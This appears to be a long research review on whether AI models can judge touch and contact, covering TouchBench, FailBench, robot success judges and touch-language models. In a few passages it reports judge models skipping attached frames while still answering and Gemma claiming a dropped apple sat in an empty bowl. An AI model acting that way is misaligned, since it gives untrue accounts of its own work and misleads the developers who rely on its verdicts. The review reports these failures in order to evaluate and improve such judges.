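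2. The program summarises each clip in 34 statistics. Fourteen describe force, such as the peak total and the peak at each fingertip. Eight describe the contact, including its area and how the pressure rises and falls. Ten describe vibration and two describe the movement of the wrist.
3. It rounds the numbers and writes them on one line in a fixed order, with entries such as "contact area 41 taxels". (A taxel is a single pressure sensor.)
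4. The prompt presents the frames and the line of numbers for the first clip, then those for the second, then the question.
5. The model answers with a letter.

A five-second clip contains about 67,000 glove readings (5 × 98 × 137), so this is a drastic summary. The advantage of text is that any model can read it, including commercial models that outsiders cannot modify.

The table shows accuracy on comparisons where the camera could not see the answer.

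| Model | Film only | Touch text only | Film and touch text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 50.0% | 64.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Average of the four | 49.8% | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 67.4% | 69.4% | 73.1% |

Touch text helped every model, but without training, all four did better with touch text alone than with the film added. Adding the film lowered InternVL's score by almost 11 points and Opus's by only 2.5. InternVL also became less consistent, choosing the same clip in both orders for 67 percent of pairs with touch text alone but only 50 percent with the film added. The frames may have distracted it from the numbers, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

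For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, training it further on clips from four of the people and testing it on the fifth, and repeated this for each person. Touch text raised the fine-tuned model's score from 67.4 to 73.1 percent, and the film now improved the score instead of lowering it. When the model received the film and the glove's signal directly through a trained encoder, it scored only 67.3 percent, no better than with the film alone.

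The benefit was largest for objects that push back against the hand. Touch text raised the trained model's accuracy from 56 to 86 percent for judging how inflated a ball was, from 62 to 82 percent for the strength of wind, from 61 to 78 percent on pillows, and from 68 to 84 percent for how full a bottle was.

From touch text alone, the four untrained models scored an average of about 82 percent on balls but only 52 percent on pillows. A firmer ball usually produces a higher peak force, so a model can answer from that number alone. Pillows may require several numbers together, because someone can press a soft pillow hard. Training apparently helped the model learn to combine these numbers with the film, though this result comes from only 59 pairs.

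Text was a good format for these measurements, but a conventional machine-learning program (a set of decision trees) made better use of them than the trained Qwen did. On objects that had not appeared in training, the decision trees scored 70.3 percent on all comparisons from the 34 statistics, while Qwen scored 62.7 percent from the same statistics as text. Qwen scored 74.9 percent when it also had the film, so its advantage seems to lie in combining touch with the picture.

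### Swapping the numbers

To check whether the models used the touch readings, the researchers replaced each clip's line of numbers with one from another clip, then removed the line. They reran these tests from the start, so the figures for the correct readings differ slightly from those above.

| Model and input | Correct readings | Another clip's readings | No readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, film and touch | 72.9% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
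| Trained Qwen, touch only | 71.7% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| Untrained Qwen, touch only | 69.8% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Untrained InternVL, film and touch | 53.6% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

The trained Qwen did worse with the film and the wrong touch readings than with the film alone, as one would expect if it relied on the readings. When it had only touch, the wrong readings lowered its score by 17 points. The wrong readings barely changed InternVL's score, so it seems to have made little use of touch readings when it also had the film.

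The researchers also retrained Qwen, leaving out one group of statistics at a time. Without the force statistics, its accuracy fell from 72.9 to 68.4 percent, and swapping the readings then lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points instead of 13. Removing the numbers for contact, vibration or wrist movement made little difference. Nearly all the benefit of touch therefore came from how hard the hand pressed.

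In an earlier run, the two Claude models received the frames as files they did not have to open. When they also had touch text, Sonnet answered 3,769 of the 4,102 comparisons without opening the files, and Opus answered 3,829 without opening them. The researchers discarded those results and put the frames directly in the prompt. A developer who supplies a recording as an attachment should check that the judge opens it.

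### Where touch didn't help

Touch text helped little on absolute questions. When the answer was hidden, it raised the untrained models' average accuracy only from 50.2 to 51.1 percent. The trained model rose from 63.3 to 66.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On objects not seen in training, touch text lowered the trained model's accuracy on these questions from 55.1 to 53.1 percent.

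This is because the glove's readings are in the sensor's own units, not in newtons. A peak of 1,500 doesn't show whether a ball is firm unless the model can compare it with what firm balls usually produce. A second clip provides a comparison. In the tests of the trained model, both clips in a pair also came from the same person, so differences in hand size or strength mostly cancelled out. A shop would lose that advantage if each employee squeezed a different pillow.

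Touch text also failed to help with textures hidden under the hand. Adding it to the film lowered the trained model's accuracy from 87.5 to 45.8 percent on one pair of materials (from 21 to 11 correct answers out of 24), and from 65 to 55 percent on the mesh and the board. The researchers conclude that the statistics carry little information about texture. That may be too strong for the mesh, because three of the four untrained models chose correctly 67 to 76 percent of the time from touch text alone. But the same models did worse on visible pairs of the same materials, where the glove should have been equally informative, so the higher scores may be luck.

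Phone vibration was too fast for the glove to capture, and the trained model's accuracy on phones stayed at chance (47 percent). Removing the vibration statistics from its training did not lower that accuracy, so the statistics probably held nothing useful for this task.

Models also seldom mentioned what they could learn from touch unless asked. When Qwen described clips in its own words, adding touch text brought its descriptions slightly closer to reference captions that mentioned the hidden properties. This improvement largely disappeared after training. Replacing a clip's touch readings with another clip's had much less effect than removing them, so even the initial improvement may have had little to do with what the hand felt.

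### Cues that the trained model found in the film

Qwen's accuracy on hidden comparisons rose from 49.8 to 67.4 percent after training on video alone. Qwen cannot see through an opaque bottle, so the frames must have contained something that correlated with the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 82 percent on real and fake fruit, and from 42 to 88 percent on the first pair of hidden textures.

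The researchers suspect that the camera picks up proxy cues. Their best example is a task with elastic bands, in which the footage doesn't show how many bands a person is stretching but does show how thick the bundle looks. When the researchers tried 20 of these comparisons themselves, they felt able to judge 16 from the thickness and got 13 right.

Some of the cues may reflect an object's physical properties. If a full bottle makes an arm rise more slowly, the movement is evidence of weight, as it was for Runeson and Frykholm's viewers. A model that used this cue would be judging the lift rather than exploiting an accident of the recording, but the study doesn't establish which the model did. On new objects handled by a person who was not in the training set, the film-only model scored 64 percent on hidden comparisons, so at least some of what it had learned applied beyond the original objects.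 Adding touch text raised the score to 68 percent, but the gain shrank from about four points to less than two when every task counted equally.

The researchers found a more obvious proxy cue in another of their tests. Using 20 hours of public footage recorded with a different glove, they asked which of two actions ranked higher on force, contact area or length of touch. In the first version, many questions compared a one-handed action with a two-handed one, and the two-handed action was correct 82 percent of the time, so a model could score well by counting hands.

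The final version only partly fixed this problem. A simple program that saw only the written descriptions of the two actions still answered 59.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. After training, Qwen scored 67.1 percent from the film and 75.5 percent with touch readings added. On the questions least affected by the shortcuts, it scored 63.2 and 72.0 percent, so the benefit of touch did not depend on the shortcuts. But the researchers had computed the answers from the same glove signals that the model received as text. The test therefore shows that a model can find and compare measurements, which is easier than inferring how something feels.

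### Five people and one glove

*TouchBench* is small, and its results vary from person to person. In tests of the trained model, touch text improved accuracy on hidden comparisons by 8.9 and 12.0 points for two of the five people, by 2.9 for a third, and by almost nothing for the other two. The published 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain, 3.0 to 8.4 points, is calculated as if every comparison were independent, but the same clips and people appear in many comparisons, so the real uncertainty is larger.

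One researcher sorted the questions into visible and hidden, and no one else repeated the sorting as a check. The researchers first classed the liquid in a semi-transparent amber bottle as visible, but when they checked later, they could see no difference in level in any frame they inspected, so they moved those clips to the hidden group.

The evidence that the camera misses something also comes largely from different tasks than the evidence that touch restores it. The ball, pillow and wind tasks had no visible version to compare with the hidden one. Five tasks had both, and on their hidden versions the trained model scored 62.9 percent from film alone and 62.2 percent with touch text added. Only the bottle task supports both claims. Models did better with transparent bottles than opaque ones, and adding touch text improved the trained model's results on the opaque ones.

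The study scores answers against physical facts, such as how full a bottle was, and nobody rated how soft the pillows felt. It therefore tests whether a signal reaches the model but not whether the model's verdict would match a person's. People's judgments can differ from the physical facts even when they are holding the object. In Lederman and Klatzky's first experiment, people chose the closest match in hardness 94 percent of the time but the closest match in weight only 65 percent of the time. A model that always identified the heavier bottle would disagree with people whenever two bottles felt the same to them.

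### Guessing weight from a photograph

A photograph of an object that nobody is handling gives a model even less information. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs, including their weight, density and hardness. The best scores were 41 percent for weight and 44 percent for hardness on ordinary photographs, and 59 and 64 percent on photographs from a humanoid robot's surroundings.

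These models date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the scores probably reflect problems with the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 percent for colour on the ordinary photographs but 50 percent on the robot's. Qwen 3 scored 0 percent on all six properties reported for the robot's photographs. A model guessing at random should get some multiple-choice questions right, so the zeros suggest something went wrong with the answers or the scoring.

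The official answers also differ in kind from those in *TouchBench*. Two annotators had to agree on a label for each photograph without picking anything up, and a senior annotator settled some disagreements. A high score would therefore mean that a model guesses weight from a picture as people do. This comparison is fair because the model and the annotators have the same evidence. But if a sealed carton looked heavy and was empty, the model would get credit for calling it heavy.

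## Can a model tell whether a robot made contact?

In tests from 2026, judge models did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, but barely beat chance on assembly tasks that depend on contact. Success and failure can look almost the same from a camera across the workbench. A robot's gripper can close just beside a plug instead of around it, and a plug can rest in a socket without going all the way in.

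Developers use a model's verdicts about contact, like other judges' verdicts, as training rewards and data filters. They also use them to compare policies (the programs that choose a robot's movements) and to decide whether a robot should try again. They usually treat the verdicts as correct. If the model mistakenly reports contact and the robot is rewarded for closing its gripper on nothing, the robot will learn to do so more often.

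### Judging 2,197 attempts

The broadest test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026), collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and kept each source's labels of success or failure. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. People produced most of the others by making mistakes on purpose or altering successful runs.

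The researchers tested 13 judges: six general-purpose models, two models trained for robot work, and five specialised failure detectors. Each judge received the robot's instruction and the recording, and classified the attempt as a success or a failure. The table shows the balanced accuracy of six of the judges; chance is 0.50. The average leaves out one source that contains only failures.

| Judge | Average of 13 sources | Staged mistakes | Assembly |
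|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Guardian (specialised) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B (specialised) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The third column covers 60 attempts from one source, where the failures were deliberate errors such as a bad grip or a misplaced object. The last column covers 124 attempts from *REASSEMBLE* (2025), a dataset in which a person steers a robot arm to fit pegs, gears and connectors into a board. With so few attempts, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini's 0.60 runs from 0.51 to 0.69. A majority vote of the three best judges didn't help, scoring only 0.55 on assembly.

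Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges' accuracy approaches chance when success depends on contact. The assembly scores fit that conclusion, but the sources also differ in other ways. The assembly parts are small, and a judge may need to know the board to recognise a properly seated part. The researchers also reviewed some of the errors by hand and found that judges mostly noticed when a robot picked up the wrong object, but missed grippers that closed on nothing and grasps that slipped. They didn't label every attempt this way, and they say the pattern is not a statistical finding.

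The study also has no human scores for the same videos, so it's unclear whether the videos lacked the evidence or the models overlooked it. The person steering the arm in REASSEMBLE felt the contact forces through the controls, which gave them evidence the camera couldn't record. However, the dataset's makers later checked the labels against the videos, which suggests that people can see at least some of the outcomes that models miss.

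### Success unless proven otherwise

Gemma's written reasoning shows how some of the errors arise. The model often identified the doubtful detail and then answered "success" anyway. After one failed stacking attempt, it wrote that there was no reason to believe the robot had failed. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but Gemma reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In a third, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two others showed them on the table, and Gemma relied on the first.

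On the source that contains only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised just 12 of 30, and Gemma 22.

Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. The researchers take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't correct the model's tendency to report success. The wrong answers weren't rushed, but hard cases probably lead to longer reasoning anyway. A proper test would vary how long a model reasons about the same recordings.

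Cropping the recording raised Gemini's average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. Gemini looked at four frames, drew a box around the region needed to judge the outcome, and then judged the cropped recording. The crop corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160. The largest gain, 10.7 points, came from one of the simulated sources, where the important object was small in a wide view. Cropping removes distractions but can't show the inside of a socket. On assembly, it corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled nine, a difference that could easily be luck.

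### Judges that lean towards failure

Other judges make the opposite error and reject attempts that succeeded. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) presents a system that generates video of what would happen if a robot carried out a given series of movements, so that developers can compare policies without running them on a robot. GPT-5 judges whether each generated attempt succeeds. Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 on 100 real recordings with human labels, half of them successes. It matched the label on 78, correctly rejecting 45 of the 50 failures but accepting only 33 of the 50 successes.

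The prompts may explain part of the difference. Wu and Gao told GPT-5 to answer "success" only if the robot had fully completed the task, whereas Gemma seems to have answered "success" unless there was reason to doubt it. Under these rules, GPT-5 would mark an unclear case as a failure and Gemma would mark it as a success, even if both saw the same thing. But nobody has compared the two rules using the same model and recordings, so this explanation is untested.

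Training can also bias a model toward one answer. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialised detectors in FailBench, answered "failure" for all 30 failures in one set, but also for 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported 80.6 percent accuracy on recordings of which 79.7 percent were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

The direction of the errors matters most when success is rare, as it is early in training. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100. A judge with GPT-5's error rates would reward 66 of the successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so 58 percent of its rewards would go to failures. If the error rates were reversed, so that the judge accepted 90 percent of successes and rejected 66 percent of failures, it would reward 90 successes and 306 failures. Then 77 percent of its rewards would go to failures, although its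 balanced accuracy would still be 0.78.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by screening out most attempts before they reach the judge. A program first compares each frame with generated pictures of a successful attempt. If no frame is a close match, the attempt earns no success reward. Otherwise, the program shows the judge the closest frame beside pictures of the starting position and of success.

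In a small test on closing a tap, the judge was right 42 percent of the time without the picture of success and 100 percent of the time with it. Its accuracy also depended on which frame it was shown. When the robot's arm was far from where it would be in a good attempt, the judge accepted only 20 percent of successes and rejected 80 percent of failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.50. When the arm was close, the judge made no errors. These figures come from one task with a plainly visible result, but they suggest that some errors occur because the judge lacks information about what success should look like.

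### Why specialised judges disappoint

All five specialised detectors in FailBench scored lower on average than the general-purpose models they were built from. Guardian came closest, at 0.627 against 0.629, but only because two of the sources came from its developers. On those two it averaged 0.80 and the original model 0.57. On the other eleven it scored 0.60 and the original 0.64.

A specialised judge can be very good at the job it was trained for. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed judges two frames and asked which was closer to completing the task. The difference could be as small as a gripper a millimetre out of place. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A much smaller model, trained on successes and failures from the same policy and tasks, scored 93.6 percent,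 and 91.4 percent when the objects were new.

A version of the judge trained only on successes was 26 percent less accurate on pairs that compared a success with a failure. Sudhakar and colleagues also used their judge to choose among possible next movements, which raised the robot's success rate by 11 percent on real tasks. So the poor FailBench results mainly show that this kind of training doesn't transfer well to other robots and tasks, which may not matter in a factory where one robot does one job.

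### The newest models

FailBench leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. *RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) tested several of them, alongside a judge trained on 52,598 attempts, on two sets of recordings. One set showed the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appeared in the judge's training data. The other came from laboratories and robots that were not in that data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

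| Judge | Main-camera frames | SO-101 arm | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| The model it was built from | 10 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

RoboJev's training raised its score by seven points on the familiar robot but made no clear difference on the others. On unfamiliar recordings, its estimates of the probability of success were often too low, so its bias also changed with the setting.

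Both sets come from collections that FailBench also sampled. On the SO-101, the newest models did better than any judge in FailBench, where the best score was 0.78. But Navasardyan and colleagues had kept only the attempts of the most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to spot. On the other robots, the newest models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 0.83 in FailBench. That comparison puts the newest models at a disadvantage, because they saw only four frames and FailBench left out partly completed attempts.

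Neither set includes assembly like REASSEMBLE's. Two of the SO-101 tasks, putting a ring on a peg and unclipping a cable, involve contact, and Astra and Sol scored 96 percent on them. But a ring on a peg is visible on camera, so this doesn't show that the models could tell a fully inserted plug from one that is a millimetre short.

Sometimes people can't tell from the video either. Chen's tests also included 200 recordings that hobbyists and researchers had shared online. The person who labelled them found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure. On the remaining 135, the newest models were right 93 to 94 percent of the time. A judge that must answer yes or no would also give a verdict on the 65 unclear recordings.

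### What a robot can sense without a camera

Robots have a form of proprioception. Joint sensors measure the angles of the joints, and a program can use these to calculate the hand's position. Another reading shows how wide the gripper is open. Some robots have a wrist sensor that measures force along three axes and torque (twisting force) around them. Others estimate these forces from the joints. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) uses motor current, which reflects contact without a separate force sensor.

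Force readings can show stages of an insertion that a camera misses. In REASSEMBLE's recordings of a waterproof connector, the arm moves freely for about the first fifth of the attempt. The force then changes as the plug touches the socket and the operator searches for the right alignment. The force drops briefly when the plug lines up, and the gripper then pushes until the connector snaps into place. When a robot puts down a peg, the force reading returns almost to zero as the weight leaves the gripper.

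*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in force can come from the intended contact or from a collision, and that a wrist sensor can't show where the contact happened. A camera helps distinguish intended contact from a collision. Joint readings are another clue to contact, because an arm that stops short of its commanded position has probably hit something.

FailBench used none of this information, although four of its sources had recorded force or sound. Its scores therefore measure how well judges do with pictures, but not how much they would improve with the robot's other recordings.

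### Finding the moment of failure

*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge proprioceptive data, but not force data. Its program finds the moments when the gripper starts or stops opening or closing, or the arm starts or stops moving. It selects video frames from those moments and describes the movements between them in plain sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro then uses descriptions of the frames and the movements to decide whether the attempt failed, how it failed, and when the failure began.

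The timing can be hard to see. In one recording, the gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill it caused wasn't visible until 16.4 seconds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short recordings, which averaged 12 seconds.

| Input | Success or failure | Type of failure | Start of failure, within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and movement data | 99.3 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
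| Video only | 98.2 | 57.4 | 30.8 |
| Movement data only | 90.3 | 15.0 | 23.7 |

The movement data more than doubled the judge's accuracy on timing, though the judge needed the video to identify what had happened. The movement data barely changed its accuracy on whether the robot had failed, which was already near the maximum. About nine in ten of these recordings show failures, so the 90.3 percent in the last row is hardly better than always answering "failure".

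As in TouchBench, accuracy depended on the form of the data. Gemini found the start of the failure 27.8 percent of the time from ordinary video frames alone, and 48.0 percent of the time when it also received a table of raw readings. ProTracer's selected frames and written descriptions raised this to 71.2 percent.

Success was harder to judge on 100 longer recordings, which left more room for improvement. Adding the raw readings raised accuracy only from 67 to 68 percent. ProTracer reached 87 percent, but it also changes which frames the model sees, so the movement data may not explain the whole gain.

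Gripper and arm positions also show only part of what happens at the point of contact. They can show that the jaws closed completely, which suggests the gripper missed the object. They are less useful for telling whether a plug is secure, because a loose plug and a locked one may be in nearly the same position.

### What force adds

The evidence on force comes from robots that use force readings to act, rather than from judges of finished recordings. In Contact Harness, GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm. It uses camera images and force and joint readings to decide what contact the robot has made and choose the next movement. One of the two real robots also gives it readings from touch sensors on the fingers, and on that robot it fully inserted connectors of 15 types in 136 of 150 attempts.

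Shan and colleagues then hid the force readings from the model in four simulated tasks. Success fell from 38 to 33 of 40 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The way the robot succeeded changed more clearly. With force readings, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the model was carefully aligning the peg. Without them, all seven successful insertions relied on a final hard push that the instructions called for. The model could often complete the insertion without force readings, but it seems to have been much worse at telling how the peg was sitting.

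The written instructions, which explained the steps of each task and how to interpret the sensors, mattered more than the readings. Without the instructions, the robot succeeded in only 17 of 40 attempts and never completed an insertion, even though the model still had the force data. The experiment didn't test advice about the sensors separately from advice about the task. The low-level controls kept using force when the model didn't receive force data, so the test probably understates how much the whole robot depends on force.

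Other experiments had similar results. In *TacZero* (2026), a general-purpose model inserted a peg in 15 of 20 attempts when it received touch readings as numbers, compared with 10 of 20 without them, though the test is too small to be strong evidence. *ContactDP* (2026) reports a larger effect in a policy trained to insert connectors. Adding force readings raised its success rate from 40–70 percent, depending on the connector, to 87–93 percent, and also adding touch sensors raised it to at least 96 percent. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an apple-peeling robot was more likely to make peeling movements without touching the apple when it had no force input.

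These results show that force readings contain useful information about contact, but not how much a judge would gain from it, because a robot can respond to what it feels by moving and trying again, while a judge has only the finished recording. Researchers could test this directly by running signal-removal tests on REASSEMBLE, which already has force and sound recordings for the attempts that judges found hardest. A microphone might catch the click of a connector locking. Navasardyan and colleagues list adding force and sound as future work.

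## Can a model given touch-sensor data judge how something feels?

A touch-language model answers questions in words about recordings from a touch sensor. In tests from 2026, the best of these models sorted objects by hardness or friction far better than chance, so they get information from the recordings. But the answers counted as correct often come from people who looked at the objects, or from other language models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge how something feels to a person who touches it.

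### From a dent in a gel to a sentence

Researchers mainly use three kinds of touch recording. In a camera-based sensor, a small camera behind a soft gel skin photographs the dent that an object makes. A pressure array, like the glove in TouchBench, measures the pressure at each of many points. A vibration recording is a wave, much like a sound recording.

As with pictures and sound, the recording reaches the language model through an encoder and a projector. Researchers train some or all of these parts on recordings paired with text. Camera-based sensors are popular because their output is already a picture, so developers can start with an encoder trained on photographs. Writing the readings as text, as in TouchBench, requires no encoder or projector but keeps far less of the signal.

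An early system, UniTouch, got round the shortage of text about touch by using photographs as a bridge. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Binding Touch to Everything*, started from existing embeddings in which a photograph of wood already lay close to the word "wood". They trained a touch encoder to place each gel picture near the photograph of the same object and away from the other photographs in the batch. For each gel picture, the training reduces

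loss = −log [ e^(s / 0.07) / Σ e^(sⱼ / 0.07) ],

where s is the gel picture's similarity to the right photograph and the sum covers every photograph in the batch. Suppose there are three photographs. If the similarity is 0.9 for the right one and 0.7 and 0.5 for the others, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss only 0.06. If the first two values change places, the loss rises to 2.9, and training adjusts the encoder accordingly.

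UniTouch could then name materials without being trained on any labelled touch recordings. On one dataset, it was right 52.7 percent of the time with prompts beginning "This feels like" and 49.3 percent with prompts beginning "This looks like".

The photographs also added information that can't be felt. When Yang and colleagues connected UniTouch to a language model and asked about the material in one gel picture, the model described a green blade of grass, probably from a lawn. The gel doesn't record the colour of what touches it, so the model presumably recognised grass and added its usual colour.

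### What the sensor measures and what the model receives

SuperTac, a newer sensor described in *Biomimetic multimodal tactile sensing enables human-like robotic perception* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), records much more than dents in its surface. It combines ultraviolet, visible and infrared cameras with a motion sensor and a layer that detects the electric charge produced when materials touch. With a skin one millimetre thick, it measures force to within about 0.06 newtons and temperature to within 0.25 °C. It detects vibrations only up to 60 hertz, well below the frequencies that human skin detects best.

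The researchers also built DOVE, a language model with about 8.5 billion parameters that interprets the sensor's output. DOVE has four encoders, for colour, texture, temperature and material. Each takes an image as input, so a program first plots the electrical signal as a curve. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose some of the signal's timing information.

DOVE's training covered six colours, three temperature conditions, ten materials and six textures, which allow at most 1,080 combinations. GPT-4 and simple scripts wrote the questions and answers. In demonstrations, a robot used DOVE to find a smooth metal cup among four and to sort objects on a table into rubbish, recycling and things to keep.

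The study reports accuracies of 94 percent or more for texture, material, colour, sliding and collisions, but these come from separate, smaller programs, each trained for one task. They show that SuperTac's recordings contain the information, but not that DOVE uses it equally well. DOVE may be able to tell metal from wood, but it has little evidence of how firm a pillow is, because its four inputs leave out force, which the sensor does measure.

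### Sorting objects by how they yield

*TouchThinker* (2026) deals more directly with felt properties. Lyu, Wu and colleagues trained models to answer questions about short videos from camera-based touch sensors, including how hard, raised, elastic and slippery an object is.

Most of a touch recording is irrelevant to any one question. Pressing reveals hardness, and sliding reveals friction. TouchThinker therefore uses the question to choose which moments to concentrate on. It sets several windows in time, and within each one a frame at time t has a weight proportional to

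e^(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the centre of the window and σ its width. If a window is centred 30 percent of the way through the clip and has a width of 10 percent, a frame halfway through has only 14 percent of the weight of one at the centre. Without this mechanism, average accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 67.0 to 61.6 percent.

The table shows accuracy in percent on objects that were not in the training data. VTV-LLM is an earlier touch-language model.

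| Model | Hardness | Raised surface | Elasticity | Friction | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 18.7 | 2.1 |
| VTV-LLM-7B | 73.9 | 75.0 | 67.3 | 56.5 | 35.6 |
| TouchThinker-7B | 79.1 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 63.4 | 40.7 |
| TouchThinker-14B | 81.2 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 46.4 |

Each quality has three levels, so random answers would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o, an old general-purpose model with no training on gel pictures, did no better. The test has only 500 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gap between GPT-4o and the trained models is far too large to be due to chance.

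A second test used new objects and new sensors. TouchThinker-7B averaged 58.6 percent across all tasks, compared with 49.3 percent for VTV-LLM-7B. One of the three supposedly unseen sensors, the GelSight Mini, is also listed among the sources of the training data, which weakens the evidence about new sensors.

A more basic problem is that some labels seem to have been judged by eye. Where recordings had no labels, Lyu and colleagues had five annotators choose the levels from the object's appearance, the touch recording and the visible dent. The annotators agreed very closely, with scores from 0.88 to 0.93, but their agreement doesn't show that people who handled the objects would give the same answers.

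### Learning touch without losing sight

Training a model on touch can damage what it already knows, and a judge still has to follow written instructions and may need to interpret a photograph. *Wake up for Touch! Mask-isolated Tactile Alignment Learning in MLLMs* presents a method called Splash, which protects the connections the model relies on most and trains only the rest.

Splash runs the model on a small sample of pictures and text, and gives each connection an importance score:

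importance = size of the weight × strength of its input.

A weight of 0.2 with an input strength of 5 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 1 scores 0.5, so the model depends less on the larger weight. In the main version, Splash freezes the most important 40 percent of weights in each layer it adapts.

A model with three billion parameters scored 79.1 on a general test of vision and language before touch training, and 10.4 after the researchers trained all its weights on touch. With Splash, it scored 78.0 and described touch slightly better than the fully trained version. The Splash version's touch descriptions averaged 4.91 out of 10 across three datasets, compared with 3.57 for the original model and 4.50 for an earlier method applied to the same model.

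These figures are good evidence that a small model can learn to handle a new kind of input without losing its ability to handle the old ones. Judging how much it learned about touch requires knowing what a score of 4.91 means.

### Scoring touch by comparing two texts

GPT-4o gave the touch scores from text alone. Its published prompt has slots for the question, the model's answer and a "correct response", but none for the photograph or the gel picture. The instructions state that the question was about an image and that the correct response describes tactile feelings. GPT-4o must score from 1 to 10 how closely the two answers agree in meaning, ignoring grammar, and then explain the score.

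The score therefore measures how similar two texts are. Suppose the reference answer for a towel is "soft, fluffy". A model that reads the softness from the gel picture and a model that recognises a towel in the photograph will both do well. If this towel has dried stiff on the line but the reference answer is still "soft", a model that correctly answers "stiff" will lose marks. The researchers also counted matching keywords, which has the same weakness because it uses the same references.

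Splash receives a photograph as well as the gel picture, so a signal-removal test would help distinguish the two models. The study varies the training in many ways but never withholds or swaps the gel picture.

The value of such a score depends heavily on where the reference came from. For one of the three datasets, TacQuad, GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the references and people revised them, so GPT-4o marked answers against text it had partly written. The researchers also used only the middle frame of each TacQuad recording. A single frame can show texture but not how quickly a material springs back.

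UniTouch had a similar problem, because a model could gain points by inferring what the object looked like. Yang and colleagues wrote 400 reference captions for ordinary photographs, and GPT-4 rated descriptions of the matching gel pictures from 1 to 5. Their model averaged 3.30, and the best of three vision models averaged 2.33. With captions based on photographs, "green grass" might well have raised a model's score.

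TouchThinker's open-ended questions go further in this direction. The language model DeepSeek-V4 drafted the reference answers from the object's name, such as "a microfiber cloth", and cues about its tactile properties. It was prompted to imagine physically touching the object and write as if it were. People then checked the drafts. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4 graded the answers on five criteria, including consistency with touch, but the study doesn't report that either model received the touch recording.

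DeepSeek-V4 also wrote much of TouchThinker's training text, so it might favor TouchThinker's style when grading, though the scores don't clearly show this. On questions about handling objects, DeepSeek-V4 scored an older model, Octopi-13B, higher than TouchThinker (7.79 to 7.21), while GPT-5 scored TouchThinker higher (7.49 to 7.11). On the other two kinds of question, both graders scored TouchThinker higher.

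A fairer reference would come from people who had handled the object without seeing it.

### What people said about vibrations they felt

Research on vibration comes closer to this standard, because a phone or a game controller can play the same vibration to many people. The model in *HapticLLaMA* writes three kinds of caption for a vibration: what it feels like physically, what emotion it evokes and what it resembles. It learned from 92,070 vibration-caption pairs, with eight to ten human captions of each kind for each vibration.

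The researchers tried two ways of turning the vibration into tokens. One split the signal into its component frequencies and gave each combination of frequency and strength its own token. The other used a program designed to compress audio and produced about 29 times as many tokens. The second did slightly better, perhaps because it preserved rhythm.

After the first stage of training, 44 people each felt 32 vibrations and rated the captions from 1 to 7 for clarity and for how well they matched the sensation. This gave 16,896 ratings, or two for each caption. The researchers used these ratings to train the model to prefer captions people liked. Afterwards, two people rated captions for 20 new vibrations, and 61 percent of their ratings were above 3.5, about ten percentage points more than before.

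That improvement is weak evidence. The second group had only two people, who rated different vibrations from the first group, so a change of raters could explain the improvement. The cut-off is also generous, since the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The researchers say that the model isn't good enough for practical use.

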